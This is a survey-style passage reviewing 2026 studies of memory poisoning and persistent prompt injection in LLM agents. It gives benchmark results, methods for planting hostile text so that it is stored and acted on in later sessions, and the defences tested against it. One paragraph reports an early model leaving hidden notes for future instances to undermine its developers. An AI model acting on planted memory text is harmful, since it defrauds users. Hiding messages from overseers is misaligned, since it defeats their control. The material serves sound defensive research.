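In the other setting, the agents used ReasoningBank and continued to learn. Attack success rates rose early and stayed high. To test whether longer prompts were the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the stored experience with the same amount of descriptive text in the system instructions. The table shows the attack success rate before learning, after learning and with the descriptive text. BrowserART tests browser agents, and SafeAgentBench tests agents in the simulated home.

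| Model | BrowserART: before | After learning | Longer prompt | SafeAgentBench: before | After learning | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.0% | 51.0% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 27.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.0% | 22.0% | 17.0% | 30.1% | 36.8% | 26.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.0% | 64.0% | 49.0% | 24.5% | 32.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 39.0% | 51.0% | 41.0% | 25.3% | 27.9% | 22.7% |
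| Qwen3-8B | 65.0% | 79.0% | 68.0% | 15.6% | 24.5% | 16.0% |

Length alone explains little of the increase, which is the strongest evidence in any of the three studies that the content of the experience matters. The control isn't perfect, because the extra text expanded the system instructions and so differed from the lessons in more than content. In two of the household tests, the extra text lowered the attack success rate below its starting level, so more detailed instructions may have made those models slightly more cautious.

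Zhao and colleagues think this happens because the stored lessons are all about completing tasks. A lesson from a harmless task describes how to continue and contains no example of stopping. In the office, a hundred lessons about paying invoices promptly would give the assistant no practice in declining to pay one. Retrieving more lessons at once also made GPT-4o less safe, even though each lesson was harmless.

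The researchers also read the cases where experience had turned a safe response into an unsafe one and sorted them by cause. Most involved instructions for completing tasks, either general routines or actions that are harmless in one setting and dangerous in another, such as lighting a fire. But in some cases the lesson had only taught the agent to format its output correctly, which let it complete a harmful task it had previously failed for technical reasons. These made up 0–17% of the total on BrowserART, depending on the model, and 18–39% on SafeAgentBench. Part of the measured loss of safety in the simulated home therefore came from agents getting better at carrying out tasks they hadn't reliably refused in the first place.

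### Unrelated tasks in one memory

Both of those studies tested agents on harmful requests or on histories designed to mislead. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, asked whether an agent that serves many people makes more unsafe mistakes on ordinary requests as its memory grows. They call this effect temporal memory contamination.

Counting mistakes over time doesn't answer the question. When the researchers ran an email assistant on 1,867 messages from the energy company Enron, its unsafe replies accumulated over the months, but so did those of an assistant without memory. Enron was heading for collapse, and its email was becoming more sensitive. The researchers therefore kept the test requests fixed and changed only the memory. They saved copies of the memory after every 200 messages and ran the same 40 requests against each copy, with nothing from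 the tests going back into memory. They also ran each request without memory. The measure was

q(ℓ) = (1/40) Σ U(x, ℓ)

where ℓ is the number of messages behind the memory and the sum runs over the 40 requests x. U is 1 if the reply with memory was unsafe, the reply without memory was safe, and the unsafe content matched something the agent had retrieved. Otherwise it is 0.

They applied this to the Enron mailboxes and to two invented sets of about 4,000 emails each, one from a medical practice and one from a university registrar. Across eight memory designs, q(ℓ) usually rose as memory grew. It reached about 0.3 to 0.5 on the invented emails in the designs that searched most widely, and stayed mostly between 0.1 and 0.2 in a design that kept only recent messages. Rates on the Enron mailboxes were lower.

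Summaries can create false information. In one example, two emails said that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. The memory system combined the two amounts into a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000. In other cases, the assistant gave one person's information to another or used an old address after someone had corrected it.

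The rates are much higher than a user would see in practice, because the researchers chose requests that had caused trouble in a pilot test. The model that judged the replies also flagged too many violations. A person who checked 855 pairs of replies agreed with only 81 of the 161 violations the model attributed to memory, and found none that it had missed. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every rate equally and so can't produce the upward trend. That seems too confident, because the model sometimes mistook a person's own records for someone else's, and a larger memory could lead to more of these mistakes.

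When the researchers shuffled the messages, the upward trend remained, so the amount of stored content matters more than its order. A design that stores memory as a tree was an exception, and improved considerably when the messages were shuffled. Comparing the designs suggests that broad search and summaries increase the risk, but the eight systems differed in several ways at once, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either feature.

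Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested OpenClaw and a similar agent, SecLaw, with models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The agent had saved a note in its memory about a routine task, such as checking whether a service was running. Following the note could expose a password. The researchers added up to 20,000 tokens of unrelated developer conversations and checked whether the password appeared in the agent's reply, its files or its logs. Exposure rose in all seven combinations of model and agent. With GPT-5.4, it reached two of the 20 tasks on OpenClaw and six of the 20 on SecLaw.

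The researchers suggest that the extra text draws attention away from safety instructions, and that constant mentions of settings and services make handling passwords seem normal. They didn't separate these two effects. A test with the same amount of text on an unrelated topic, such as gardening, would help separate them, since Zhao and colleagues found that length alone had little effect in their experiments.

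### What reduced the harm

The simplest remedy Shao and colleagues tried was a sentence in the prompt telling agents that memories were only for reference and that they must decide independently. The programming agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, and its rate of producing harmful code fell from 20.6% to 13.1%. In the cases with misleading ratings, unsafe behaviour fell from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Neither agent became as safe as it had been without memory.

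Zhao and colleagues mixed agents' experience from 50 harmful tasks with experience from the usual harmless ones. When the harmful examples showed the agent carrying out the task, attacks became more successful over time. Examples of refusal largely prevented this increase, even when mixed with examples of compliance, but the agent also began to refuse harmless requests and completed fewer ordinary tasks.

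Keeping only recent messages limited contamination in the email experiments. Al-Tawaha and colleagues didn't measure how much less useful this made the agents, but an office assistant with such a memory would soon forget Halden Paper's terms.

They also built a monitor that reads the request and the retrieved memories and predicts violations before the agent answers. It caught 97.0% of violations in the medical emails and 98.4% in the registrar's, but its F1 scores were only 0.692 and 0.573, so roughly half of its warnings were false. After a warning, the runtime could remove the suspicious memories, answer without memory or ask for verification. The researchers only proposed these responses, so we don't know how much harm the monitor would prevent.

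### Notes for other agents

The lessons in these experiments came from a fixed step that ran after each task. A model can also decide during a task to write something for a later session or another agent. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, published in May 2025, describes tests that Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, ran on an early version of the model. In some tests the model left hidden notes for future instances of itself, as part of an effort to undermine its developers' intentions. Apollo thought these efforts would probably not have worked in practice, but a model can still try to carry a goal into a later session through text that no outsider supplied.

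If agents can also read each other's notes, one agent's mistake can reach many others. Suppose all the company's agents could post to a shared message board, and the invoice assistant wrote that suppliers complain less when it pays them early. The purchasing and travel agents might read this and start paying early too, although no manager approved it. The board would work much like a shared memory, but a rule about what agents may save to their official memory wouldn't cover it.

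## Mid to late 2026: measuring how stored text changes later actions

A bad entry in memory, like a mistaken note on a shared message board, does harm only if an agent reads it and acts on it. Counting the bad entries in a store therefore isn't enough to predict how many bad actions will follow. Three benchmarks published between June and November 2026 measure what agents do after hostile text is planted where they will read it.

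### Storing, retrieving and acting

Earlier prompt injection benchmarks, such as AgentDojo and InjecAgent, put a malicious instruction in something the agent reads and check whether the agent follows it in the same session. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, object that these tests end before memory can have any effect. Suppose a fraudster's email tells the office assistant to send copies of invoices to an outside address, but the manager has only asked for a list of unread messages. The assistant lists the messages, forwards nothing and passes the test. But if the runtime stored the instruction when the session closed, the assistant may follow it next week when it handles an invoice.

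One-session results can also mislead in the other direction. Yang and colleagues planted the same instructions in agents that used Graphiti as their memory. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the agent followed the instruction in 4.3% of runs during the session where it first read it, and in 30.1% of runs during at least one later session. With GPT-5.4-mini, the figures were 50.5% and 2.2%. Each run had between 2 and 34 later sessions, so a planted instruction had several chances to take effect. Even so, a one-session test would have missed most of the cases where Luna followed the instruction and greatly overstated the lasting effect on GPT-5.4-mini.

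For stored text to cause harm later, three things have to happen. The runtime stores the text, a later session retrieves it, and the model acts on it. The probability of all three is

P(later harm) = P(stored) × P(retrieved | stored) × P(acted on | stored and retrieved)

The vertical bar means "given that". If the assistant stores 60% of such instructions, retrieves half of those when a relevant request arrives, and acts on 40% of the ones it retrieves, the attack works in 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 12% of cases. Reporting only one of the three rates would make the attack seem three to five times more successful than it is.

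Published figures often cover only one of these events. For example, *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports two results from *Hidden in Memory*, a study of false memories that lie dormant until a later conversation. One model stored up to 99.8% of the planted memories, and agents took the attacker's intended action in 60–89% of tests, counting only those where retrieval succeeded. The success rate for the whole attack depended strongly on the model and the memory system.

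### MPBench and the four write channels

Dash and colleagues published their benchmark, MPBench, in June 2026. Its attacker is an outsider who can't open the memory store, change the system prompt or pose as the user, and who controls only content that the agent reads, such as an email or a web page. They identify four channels through which such content can get into memory:

1. **Explicit instruction.** The content tells the agent to remember something, and the agent stores it as if the user had asked.
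2. **Standing policy.** The system prompt tells the model to save relevant or important information, and the model decides that the content qualifies.
3. **Summarisation.** The context fills up or the session ends, and a model condenses the session, including whatever the agent read.
4. **Experience into skill.** The agent completes a task and writes the steps up as a skill, including any step that came from the attacker's content.

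With the first channel, the attacker's text contains a command that a filter could look for. With the other three, the model decides what to keep, so the text can look like ordinary information. The email with Halden Paper's false 7-day terms would use the second channel. It contains no request to remember anything, but payment terms are the kind of information an office assistant should save.

The fourth channel may have the longest-lasting effects. Hermes revises its skills after using them, and Dash and colleagues argue that it treats any step that ran without an error as sound. Later steps may then come to depend on a harmful step. They infer this from the agent's design, since MPBench checks only one later session and can't show how a skill changes over many uses.

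MPBench has 3,240 test cases in six attack classes, with 600 cases in each class except the one for skills, which has 240. In the first session of each case, the agent performs a task that exposes it to the hostile content, and a language model then checks whether the memory store contains the attacker's message, word for word or paraphrased. In the second session, the agent gets a new request on a related subject, and the language model checks whether the response reflects the planted message. Dash and colleagues report that a random sample of these judgements agreed with human ones.

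They call the second measure the retrieval success rate, but it covers both retrieval and its effect on the response. They calculate it only for cases where the agent stored the message. Multiplying the two rates therefore gives the share of all cases in which the agent stored the message and the message later influenced its response. The table shows the published rates for OpenClaw and Hermes, with the products added.

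| Attack class | OpenClaw: stored | Later influence | Both | Hermes: stored | Later influence | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct instruction to remember | 18.3% | 44.2% | 8.1% | 42.7% | 86.3% | 36.8% |
| Instruction that takes effect when the user agrees to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 9.4% | 76.0% | 92.8% | 70.5% |
| Repeated claim that survives summarisation | 45.1% | 11.3% | 5.1% | 85.2% | 69.9% | 59.5% |
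| False fact | 8.3% | 5.9% | 0.5% | 64.5% | 42.1% | 27.2% |
| False record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 3.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% | 26.0% |
| Harmful step in a new skill | – | – | – | 58.3% | 61.7% | 36.0% |
| Average | 34.3% | 17.4% | 5.3% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 42.7% |

The attacks worked from start to finish in about 5% of cases on OpenClaw and 43% on Hermes. OpenClaw doesn't write its own skills, so it has no result for the last class. On the five classes tested on both agents, the average success rate against Hermes was 44%.

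How the attacks compare also depends on the product. On OpenClaw, the instruction that waits for the user's agreement got into memory almost four times as often as the direct instruction. But once stored, it influenced the agent less than a third as often, so the two attacks were about equally successful overall. False facts like the 7-day terms succeeded in 1 of 200 cases on OpenClaw, but in more than a quarter of cases on Hermes.

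### Why Hermes did worse

Dash and colleagues give two reasons for the gap. First, Hermes writes to memory more readily. Its system prompt has a broader policy on what to save, and the runtime condenses the memory once it reaches 2,200 characters. Hostile content can help fill the memory to that limit. Second, Hermes preloads its memory into the system prompt, so the planted message is present whatever the user asks. In OpenClaw, they say, the model has to search for it.

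The second difference seems to matter more. On the five shared classes, Hermes stored the attacker's message twice as often as OpenClaw, but a stored message influenced it nearly four times as often. The experiment doesn't show whether the message had more influence because it was always in the context or because the system prompt gave it more authority. The two agents also differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would use one agent and change only how it loads its memory.

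The 5% figure doesn't hold for OpenClaw in every setup, either. The Hacker News' *New MemGhost Attack Plants Persistent False Memories in AI Agents* (2026) reports far higher success against OpenClaw with a different model and a different attack, which targeted core memory files that the runtime loads in every session.

Both agents in MPBench used GPT-OSS-120B, and other models might store or follow more or less of what they read. There is some reason to expect less, because the smaller model in the same family, gpt-oss-20b, followed plain injected commands far more often than most of the models that Ye and colleagues tested.

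For email, Slack and web browsing, the researchers also delivered the hostile content artificially. They put it beside the user's request, in a block labelled as untrusted external data, instead of having the agent fetch it with a tool. The label may have made the model more careful than it would be in ordinary use, but this setup guaranteed that the agent saw the content, which a real attacker can't count on.

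### MemoryDojo: one planted text, many later sessions

MPBench compares two complete agents over two sessions. MemoryDojo, which Yang and colleagues released in November 2026, tests the same agent with five different memory systems over up to 60 sessions. The systems are A-MEM, Graphiti, Letta, Mem0 and Memora, which extracts facts and links each one to a full record of the session it came from.

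The benchmark has 155 trajectories, which are sequences of ordinary tasks with one task per session. The tasks come from four domains: office work, travel, banking and Slack. In 93 trajectories all the tasks belong to one domain, in 31 the domains alternate, and in another 31 the same mixed tasks follow a long history of harmless conversations. In each run, the researchers add hostile text to one tool result, usually in the first session, and don't interfere again. The text is meant to make the agent take a specific action in later tasks, such as transferring $10 to a certain account or recommending a certain hotel.

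Two of the benchmark's measures describe what happens after that first session:

RSR = later sessions that retrieved planted text / all later sessions

BRT = later sessions in which the agent did what the attacker wanted / all later sessions

RSR is the retrieval success rate, and BRT is task-level behavioural reach, or later-task reach. Both measures pool the later sessions of all runs. A language model judges whether each session retrieved the planted text. A session counts if any retrieved entry contains the whole text, a reworded version or a recognisable part. MPBench uses RSR to mean the later influence of a stored message, so the two benchmarks' RSR figures aren't comparable.

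The table shows the results for the single-domain trajectories. The agent used GPT-5.6 Luna as its model, and the researchers had not adapted the hostile text to any memory system. The last column shows the share of runs in which the agent did what the attacker wanted at least once after the first session.

| Memory system | Runs that stored the text | Later sessions that retrieved it (RSR) | Acted on when retrieved | Later-task reach (BRT) | Runs affected at least once |
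|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.9% | 89.8% | 23.4% | 21.0% | 45.7% |
| Memora | 97.9% | 86.2% | 23.7% | 20.4% | 38.7% |
| Letta | 98.9% | 64.9% | 23.6% | 15.3% | 16.7% |
| Mem0 | 60.8% | 56.7% | 13.9% | 7.9% | 14.5% |
| Graphiti | 98.4% | 33.4% | 23.2% | 7.8% | 24.7% |

If the agent does what the attacker wants only after retrieving the hostile text, later-task reach should equal the retrieval rate multiplied by the rate of acting on retrieved text. For A-MEM, the unrounded figures give 89.84% × 23.39% = 21.01%, and the paper reports 21.02%. The match is just as close for the other four systems, and for all five in a second set of runs with hostile text adapted to each system. If Yang and colleagues counted each rate separately, the match means that practically all the later harm came through memory, not through coincidence or changes an earlier session had made to the test environment.

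The last two columns differ because one counts sessions and the other counts runs. With A-MEM, the attack affected nearly half of the runs but only a fifth of the later sessions. With Letta, the two figures are almost the same, which suggests the attack affected few runs but recurred in most of their sessions. Letta's core memory could produce this pattern because it is always in the context.

### Why Graphiti retrieved less than A-MEM

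A-MEM and Graphiti both stored the hostile text in more than 98% of runs, and once a session had retrieved it, the agent acted on it about equally often with either system. A-MEM's reach was 2.7 times Graphiti's because A-MEM retrieved the text 2.7 times as often.

A-MEM's notes can keep much of a session's original wording, and its search returns whole notes. An instruction buried in an email therefore comes back with everything else from that session. Graphiti also keeps the full text, but in this test its search returned only the extracted facts. In one banking run that Yang and colleagues inspected, the store held the hostile text word for word, but none of the facts the search returned included it.

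In the office, Graphiti might turn the fraudster's email into the fact that Halden Paper sent a message about invoices, and leave out the instruction to forward them. But the instruction would still be in the store, and it could reach the model again if a developer changed the search settings to return original messages, perhaps to improve the assistant's answers. This filtering would also help less against the 7-day terms, because Graphiti is designed to extract relations such as a supplier's payment terms.

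Mem0 stored the text least often, probably because its extraction step drops whatever doesn't look like a fact worth keeping. In later sessions, the agent retrieved the text more often with Mem0 than with Graphiti, but it acted on what it retrieved less often than with any other system.

### How planted text gets copied

Yang and colleagues distinguish persistence, where planted text stays in the entries that the first session wrote, from propagation, where it spreads to entries written later. The runtime leaves retrieved memories out of the record it writes after each session, so a session can't copy the text just by retrieving it. Copies appear when the text affects what the agent says or does, or when the memory system revises an older entry.

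Suppose the assistant retrieves the instruction to forward invoices and forwards one. When the session is written to memory, that action may become a new entry, such as "The assistant sends copies of invoices to this address." The entry describes something the assistant actually did, so it looks like an established practice, and it contains no reference to the fraudster's email.

With A-MEM, 60% of the sessions that retrieved planted text retrieved only original entries, 32% retrieved both originals and copies, and 8% only copies. Deleting the originals would therefore have left hostile text in about 40% of those sessions. For the other four systems, the share was between 18% and 38%.

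When Yang and colleagues adapted the hostile text to each memory system, the share of these sessions with copies rose by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the system. Later-task reach also rose, by 1.6 points for Graphiti, 23 for A-MEM and 31 for Letta. Letta's retrieval rate rose only from 65% to 72%, but the share of retrievals in which the agent acted on the text rose from 24% to 64%. Yang and colleagues suggest that several copies make an instruction seem more credible. Following the instruction could also produce the copies, because an agent that follows an instruction more often creates more records of having followed it.

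### Other tasks and other models

Text planted for one kind of task sometimes affected others. In the mixed trajectories, agents with A-MEM retrieved the planted text in 82% of later sessions in its own domain and 66% of those in other domains. They acted on it in 27% of sessions in its own domain and 5% of those in others. For example, an assistant that had stored an instruction about bank transfers would often retrieve it while booking a hotel, but usually wouldn't act on it. Letta had the highest rate outside the planted text's domain, with agents doing what the attacker wanted in 6.4% of those sessions, while Graphiti had no such cases.

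How often retrieved text led to action varied between models. Yang and colleagues adapted the text for GPT-5.6 Luna, then reused it with three other models. With GLM-5.3-Flash and Letta, the agent retrieved the text in every later session but acted on it in only 15% of them. With GPT-5.4-mini and Memora, the agent acted on it in 49% of later sessions, more than with any other combination of model and memory system. Graphiti had the lowest later-task reach with all four models, which suggests that its advantage comes from the memory system rather than from any one model.

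### Fifty sessions of ordinary history

Most of these runs began with an empty memory, which makes retrieval easier. A-MEM writes one note per session and returns up to five, so its search could return everything in the store for the first five sessions after the attack. According to the trajectory lengths in the paper, 413 of the 709 later sessions in the single-domain runs fell within that period.

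Yang and colleagues repeated the mixed trajectories with a fuller memory, after loading about 50 harmless conversations between a user and an assistant, or roughly 500 messages. The table compares the results without and with this history.

| Memory system | Later sessions that retrieved planted text | Later-task reach | Runs affected at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% → 38.0% | 8.2% → 4.7% | 46.8% → 31.5% |
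| Memora | 74.4% → 44.2% | 8.4% → 5.3% | 60.5% → 45.2% |
| Letta | 55.7% → 7.9% | 14.3% → 0% | 37.9% → 0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% → 19.4% | 6.4% → 2.6% | 32.3% → 21.8% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% → 5.3% | 2.7% → 1.5% | 25.0% → 12.9% |

The history reduced later-task reach in every system, mainly by crowding planted text out of the search results. The agent was no more cautious about the text it did retrieve. With A-MEM and Memora, it acted on about 12% of that text with or without the history.

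Letta changed most, falling from the highest later-task reach to zero. It still stored the hostile text in 96% of runs, but the text seldom reappeared. Yang and colleagues think the existing memories influenced what the model promoted to core memory. In the single-domain trajectories, Letta's later-task reach also fell, from 46% to 7%, when the researchers planted the text halfway through a run instead of at the start. Mem0's rose slightly, from 21% to 25%.

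These results support the finding by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues that legitimate memories weaken an attack, and show that the memories don't have to concern the same subject as the victim's request. The histories were about things like documentaries, while the tasks involved bank transfers and calendars. But 50 sessions is a short history for an assistant that someone uses every day. With Memora, the attack still succeeded at least once in 45% of runs, even though the agent did what the attacker wanted in only 5% of later sessions. The share of runs matters more for an attack that needs to work only once, such as a large payment to the wrong account.

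### Combined and dormant memories

Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, tested attacks that are hard to recognise when the runtime stores them. (An earlier paper with the same short title, *MemPoison* (2026), describes a particular attack and isn't related to this benchmark.) They wrote 1,227 cases and ran them on ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash. There are three kinds of attack:

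- A single record contains the whole false claim, such as a wrong address for a company's server.
- Several records, stored at different times, each seem plausible but are harmful in combination.
- A dormant record has no effect until a particular situation arises, such as the preparation of a monthly report.

In the second kind, one email might mention that Halden Paper has opened a new office, another that this office will handle invoices from April, and a third might give the office's account number. None of the three contains a request, but an assistant that retrieves all of them may pay the wrong account.

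Without any defence, the agent gave the attacker's intended answer in 45.4% of tests with a single hostile record, 51.7% with combined records and 76.7% with dormant ones. Without hostile records, it answered correctly 94.4% of the time. GPT-5 had the highest overall corruption rate of the ten models, at 66.9%, and the older GPT-4o had the lowest, at 54.7%, so more capable models weren't necessarily safer.

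Gao and colleagues also measured how much each attack depended on the combination of records. They removed entries from the retrieved memories and compared the answers:

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

Δ₁ is the change in the answer after removing the first entry, Δ₂ the change after removing the second, and Δ₁₂ the change after removing both. Suppose a change counts as 1 and no change as 0. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one stops it, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the attack needs only the first entry, removing the second changes nothing, so Ω = 1 + 0 − 1 = 0.

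For the combined attacks, Ω averaged 0.176, while removing all the planted fragments changed the score by 0.478. The two numbers would be about equal if every fragment were essential, so in many cases one fragment probably caused most of the change, perhaps the one with the attacker's address or account number. The need to retrieve several fragments together still limited these attacks. In tests where a filter checked each record before storage, 38.6% of the combined attacks got past the filter but failed because the search didn't return all the fragments. When it did return them all, 83.6% of the attacks succeeded.

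The test design helps explain the high rate for dormant records. A record about the monthly report names that task, and the test then asks the agent to do it. The search easily finds the record, and the model gets an instruction that clearly fits. The result shows that a record can be harmful only in one situation, but the benchmark creates that situation on purpose, and a real attacker may have to wait for it.

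MemPoison's results on storage agree with MemoryDojo's. Agents were most vulnerable when they stored text in intact chunks and least vulnerable when they split it into separate facts. Text from tools and other agents also caused more corruption than text from the user, which is a concern for an office assistant that regularly reads suppliers' emails.

Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary and a colleague at the University of Regina studied when a poisoned agent begins to behave differently. They examined 2,614 simulated trajectories with four types of attack: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. Backdoor triggering and slow drift could pass checks of individual steps, and their effects appeared only in later interactions. The Regina colleague describes the study in an article republished by Stuff.

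Risk also didn't always rise steadily. In some trajectories, the agent's behaviour looked more worrying at one stage and less worrying at the next, before the attack took effect. A company that tested its assistant during a quieter stage might conclude that the problem had gone away, so the researchers recommend testing whole sequences of interactions. The article describes how these attacks can develop but gives no success rates, so it's unclear how often each type works.

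### From test rates to real attacks

None of these studies measures how often real attackers poison an agent's memory. In every test, the researchers supplied the hostile text and made sure the agent read it. MPBench's 5% and 43% are the shares of test attacks that succeeded, not the shares of OpenClaw and Hermes users who are attacked. To estimate the number of victims, someone would also need to know how many attackers try, how much of their text reaches an agent, and how often users later make a request that causes the agent to retrieve it.

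The tests favor the attacker on the last point. MPBench's second request is always on a subject related to the planted message, and MemPoison's is designed to retrieve the hostile record. In practice, an assistant might store Halden Paper's false terms and never use them because the company has stopped buying from Halden. But the tests give the attacker only one attempt per case, while a real fraudster can send the same email to thousands of companies and profit even at a low success rate.

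Microsoft's count of hidden prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons has the opposite limitation, because it covers attempts, whether or not they worked. Microsoft says the technique's effectiveness varies between assistants and has changed over time with their memory features and protections. Multiplying Microsoft's count by a success rate from MPBench or MemoryDojo wouldn't give a meaningful estimate, because the benchmarks tested different agents and kinds of text.

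## 2026: defences and what they cost

A defence can act before the runtime stores a text, when the runtime retrieves it in a later session, or just before the agent acts on it. Suppose a fraudster sends the office assistant two emails, one telling it to forward every invoice to an outside address and another saying only that Halden Paper's payment terms are now 7 days. Most of the defences tested in 2026 do better against the first email than the second.

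### Screening text before storage

A content screen reads each text and blocks it if it looks like an attack. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on the attacks in MPBench and on harmless texts. The last two columns separate attacks with an obvious pattern, such as a command or a repeated claim, from attacks that look like ordinary content.

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Caught: obvious pattern | Caught: ordinary-looking |
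|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |

PromptArmor, which uses a language model with 70 billion parameters, did best. It would probably stop the email about forwarding invoices, but it missed more than half of the attacks in the group that includes the false payment terms. Retraining the detectors on memory attacks changed little overall, and PromptArmor got worse. After retraining, PIGuard caught 46.7% of ordinary-looking attacks, up from 18.3%, but it caught slightly fewer obvious ones and raised more false alarms.

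A filter also can't block hostile text that it doesn't check. *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers* (Leong, 2026) tested an attack in which a false compliance memo sits in a company's document collection. The agent saves the memo's rule to memory and, in a later session, copies an email to the attacker. Two of the filters tested checked only the user's request, not the memo. Two others checked the retrieved documents but removed none. The attack succeeded in about 89% of runs with each of these four filters, the same as without them.

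The first two filters failed because they were in the wrong place. The other two were in the right place but were weak. One was a classifier trained on 60 examples, and the other was a language model with only 1.5 billion parameters, so we can infer little from their failure about how a stronger filter would perform there.

### Why a false fact looks ordinary

Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added plain false statements to the long chat histories in LongMemEval. There were three for each of 120 questions, making up about 1.2% of the stored text. For example, a user has 20 Spotify playlists, but the added statement gives the number as 15. The share of correct answers fell from 85% to 30%.

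The memory system Aegis screens everything before storing it. It checks the format, searches for passwords and other secrets, applies rules for injection phrases, and can then run a check with a language model. In a separate test, the full screen caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections but let through all 360 false statements. It also wrongly flagged 3.5% of harmless sentences that contain suspicious words, compared with 42.8% for two widely used detectors. The paper's abstract pairs the 83.2% with a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, which is the rate without the language model.

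A false statement of this kind contains no command, trigger or odd formatting. "15 playlists" and "20 playlists" differ by one number, and nothing in the wording shows which is true, so the screen would need another source to catch the error. In the Halden Paper example, a false email about 7-day terms and a true one about 14-day terms can be identical apart from the number, so the assistant would have to check the contract or call Halden.

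A stricter screen stops more attacks but also blocks more legitimate actions. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, Louck (2026) had language models score memories for malice from 0 to 100 and tried different cut-offs. The hostile memories had passed through a summary or a tool, so they read like ordinary notes. A cut-off that allowed every legitimate action also let through 25.9% of attacks. One that let through less than 5% of attacks allowed only a third of legitimate actions. The test was small, with 81 attacks and 27 legitimate cases.

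### Checking memories against one another

A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, looks for disagreement between lines of reasoning rather than suspicious wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes it as using consensus across an agent's reasoning paths to detect poisoning. In the office, the assistant might retrieve four records of past Halden invoices along with the fraudster's email. Reasoning from each record gives a due date 30 days after the invoice, but the email gives 7 days, so it stands out. A check like this can catch a false fact that a content screen can't, if the memory already holds enough good evidence.

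Rahman and Kim (2026), in *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, point out that an attacker can plant several entries that agree with one another, so that together they look normal and the consensus supports the attacker. If a supplier is new, the assistant has no older records to compare. The check could also reject correct information. When Halden really did change its terms on 10 March, the one correct email disagreed with every earlier record.

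### Trust labels and laundering

Instead of judging the text, the runtime can record the channel it came through and trust some channels more than others. Singh built this into an experimental memory called Nous. For a question such as "What are Halden Paper's terms?", Nous stores a probability for each possible answer and updates it when a new claim arrives:

P_new(v) = L(v) · P_old(v) / Σ_u L(u) · P_old(u)

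Here v is one possible answer, and the sum runs over all of them. L(v) is r, the reliability of the claim, if v is the answer claimed. The other answers share the remaining 1 − r. Singh sets the reliability with

r = min(provenance, content)

The content score depends on how confident the wording is, so an attacker can easily raise it. Singh wrote false claims in a confident style, and the system gave them an average content score of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged ones. The provenance score is a ceiling set by the channel, which keeps confident wording from adding extra trust.

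Suppose the assistant gives 30 days a probability of 90% and 7 days a probability of 10%, and the fraudster's email claims 7 days. The probability of 7 days rises to 73% if r = 0.96 and falls to 3% if r = 0.2. With only two possible answers, the formula treats a claim from a source that is usually wrong as evidence for the other answer. This fits Singh's finding that the defence holds at any volume of false claims if the channel's ceiling is 0.5 or lower, and fails above about 0.55.

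In Singh's simulation, four trusted statements established a fact, and an attacker then sent up to 50 false ones through a channel with a ceiling of 0.2. None of the attacks changed the stored belief. A memory that always keeps the latest claim switched to the false claim after the first false statement, and one that keeps the majority claim switched by the tenth.

This protection failed when the false claims were laundered through a trusted tool and took on the tool's label. Attack success went back to 100%, but it fell to 0% when the claims kept the label of their original source. In the office, the accounting program might import the terms from the fraudster's email. When the assistant reads them there, they must still be labelled as coming from an email.

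Singh assigned the labels by hand and didn't build the tracking that would carry an origin through tools and summaries. The tests, which were also synthetic, show that the defence needs such tracking, but not that a working agent can do it reliably.

The same ceiling also blocks true corrections. When accurate new information came through a channel with a ceiling of 0.3, the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 54% on average, and to 21% where there were many conflicting statements. Halden's real announcement of 14-day terms arrives by email, just like the fraudster's, so an assistant that distrusts all outside email enough to resist the fraud may also ignore the supplier.

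### Ranking by trust at retrieval

Aegis uses trust labels when it searches memory. It adds up several quantities to rank each entry, mainly similarity to the question, with weight w_s, and trust, with weight w_t. An internal entry has a trust value of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0. If the other quantities are equal, an untrusted entry outranks an internal one only when its similarity is higher by more than

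0.7 · w_t / w_s

With Aegis's default weights of 0.15 for trust and 0.60 for similarity, this margin is 0.175. Karunanidhi's false statements reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the true entries. The default setting therefore had almost no effect, with the agent answering 31.7% of questions correctly, compared with 30% without the defence.

Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.35 for trust and 0.45 for similarity, which raised the margin to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5%, but the new setting nearly shut out untrusted text. If an internal entry has a similarity of 0.5, an untrusted entry would need a similarity of 1.044 to outrank it, which is above the maximum of 1.

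Two further tests measured the effect of these weights when some of the untrusted text is harmless.

| Memory | Correct answers without trust ranking | With the heavier trust weight |
|---|---|---|
| False statements, plus harmless untrusted text that no question needs | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| No false statements, but the answers are in untrusted text | 85.8% | 4.2% |

The first row makes the defence look better than it is, because the defence also removed irrelevant text that could distract the model. In the second test, the search didn't return the evidence for any of the 120 questions. The agent usually answered that it didn't know, which is safer than a false answer, but the memory was useless for those questions.

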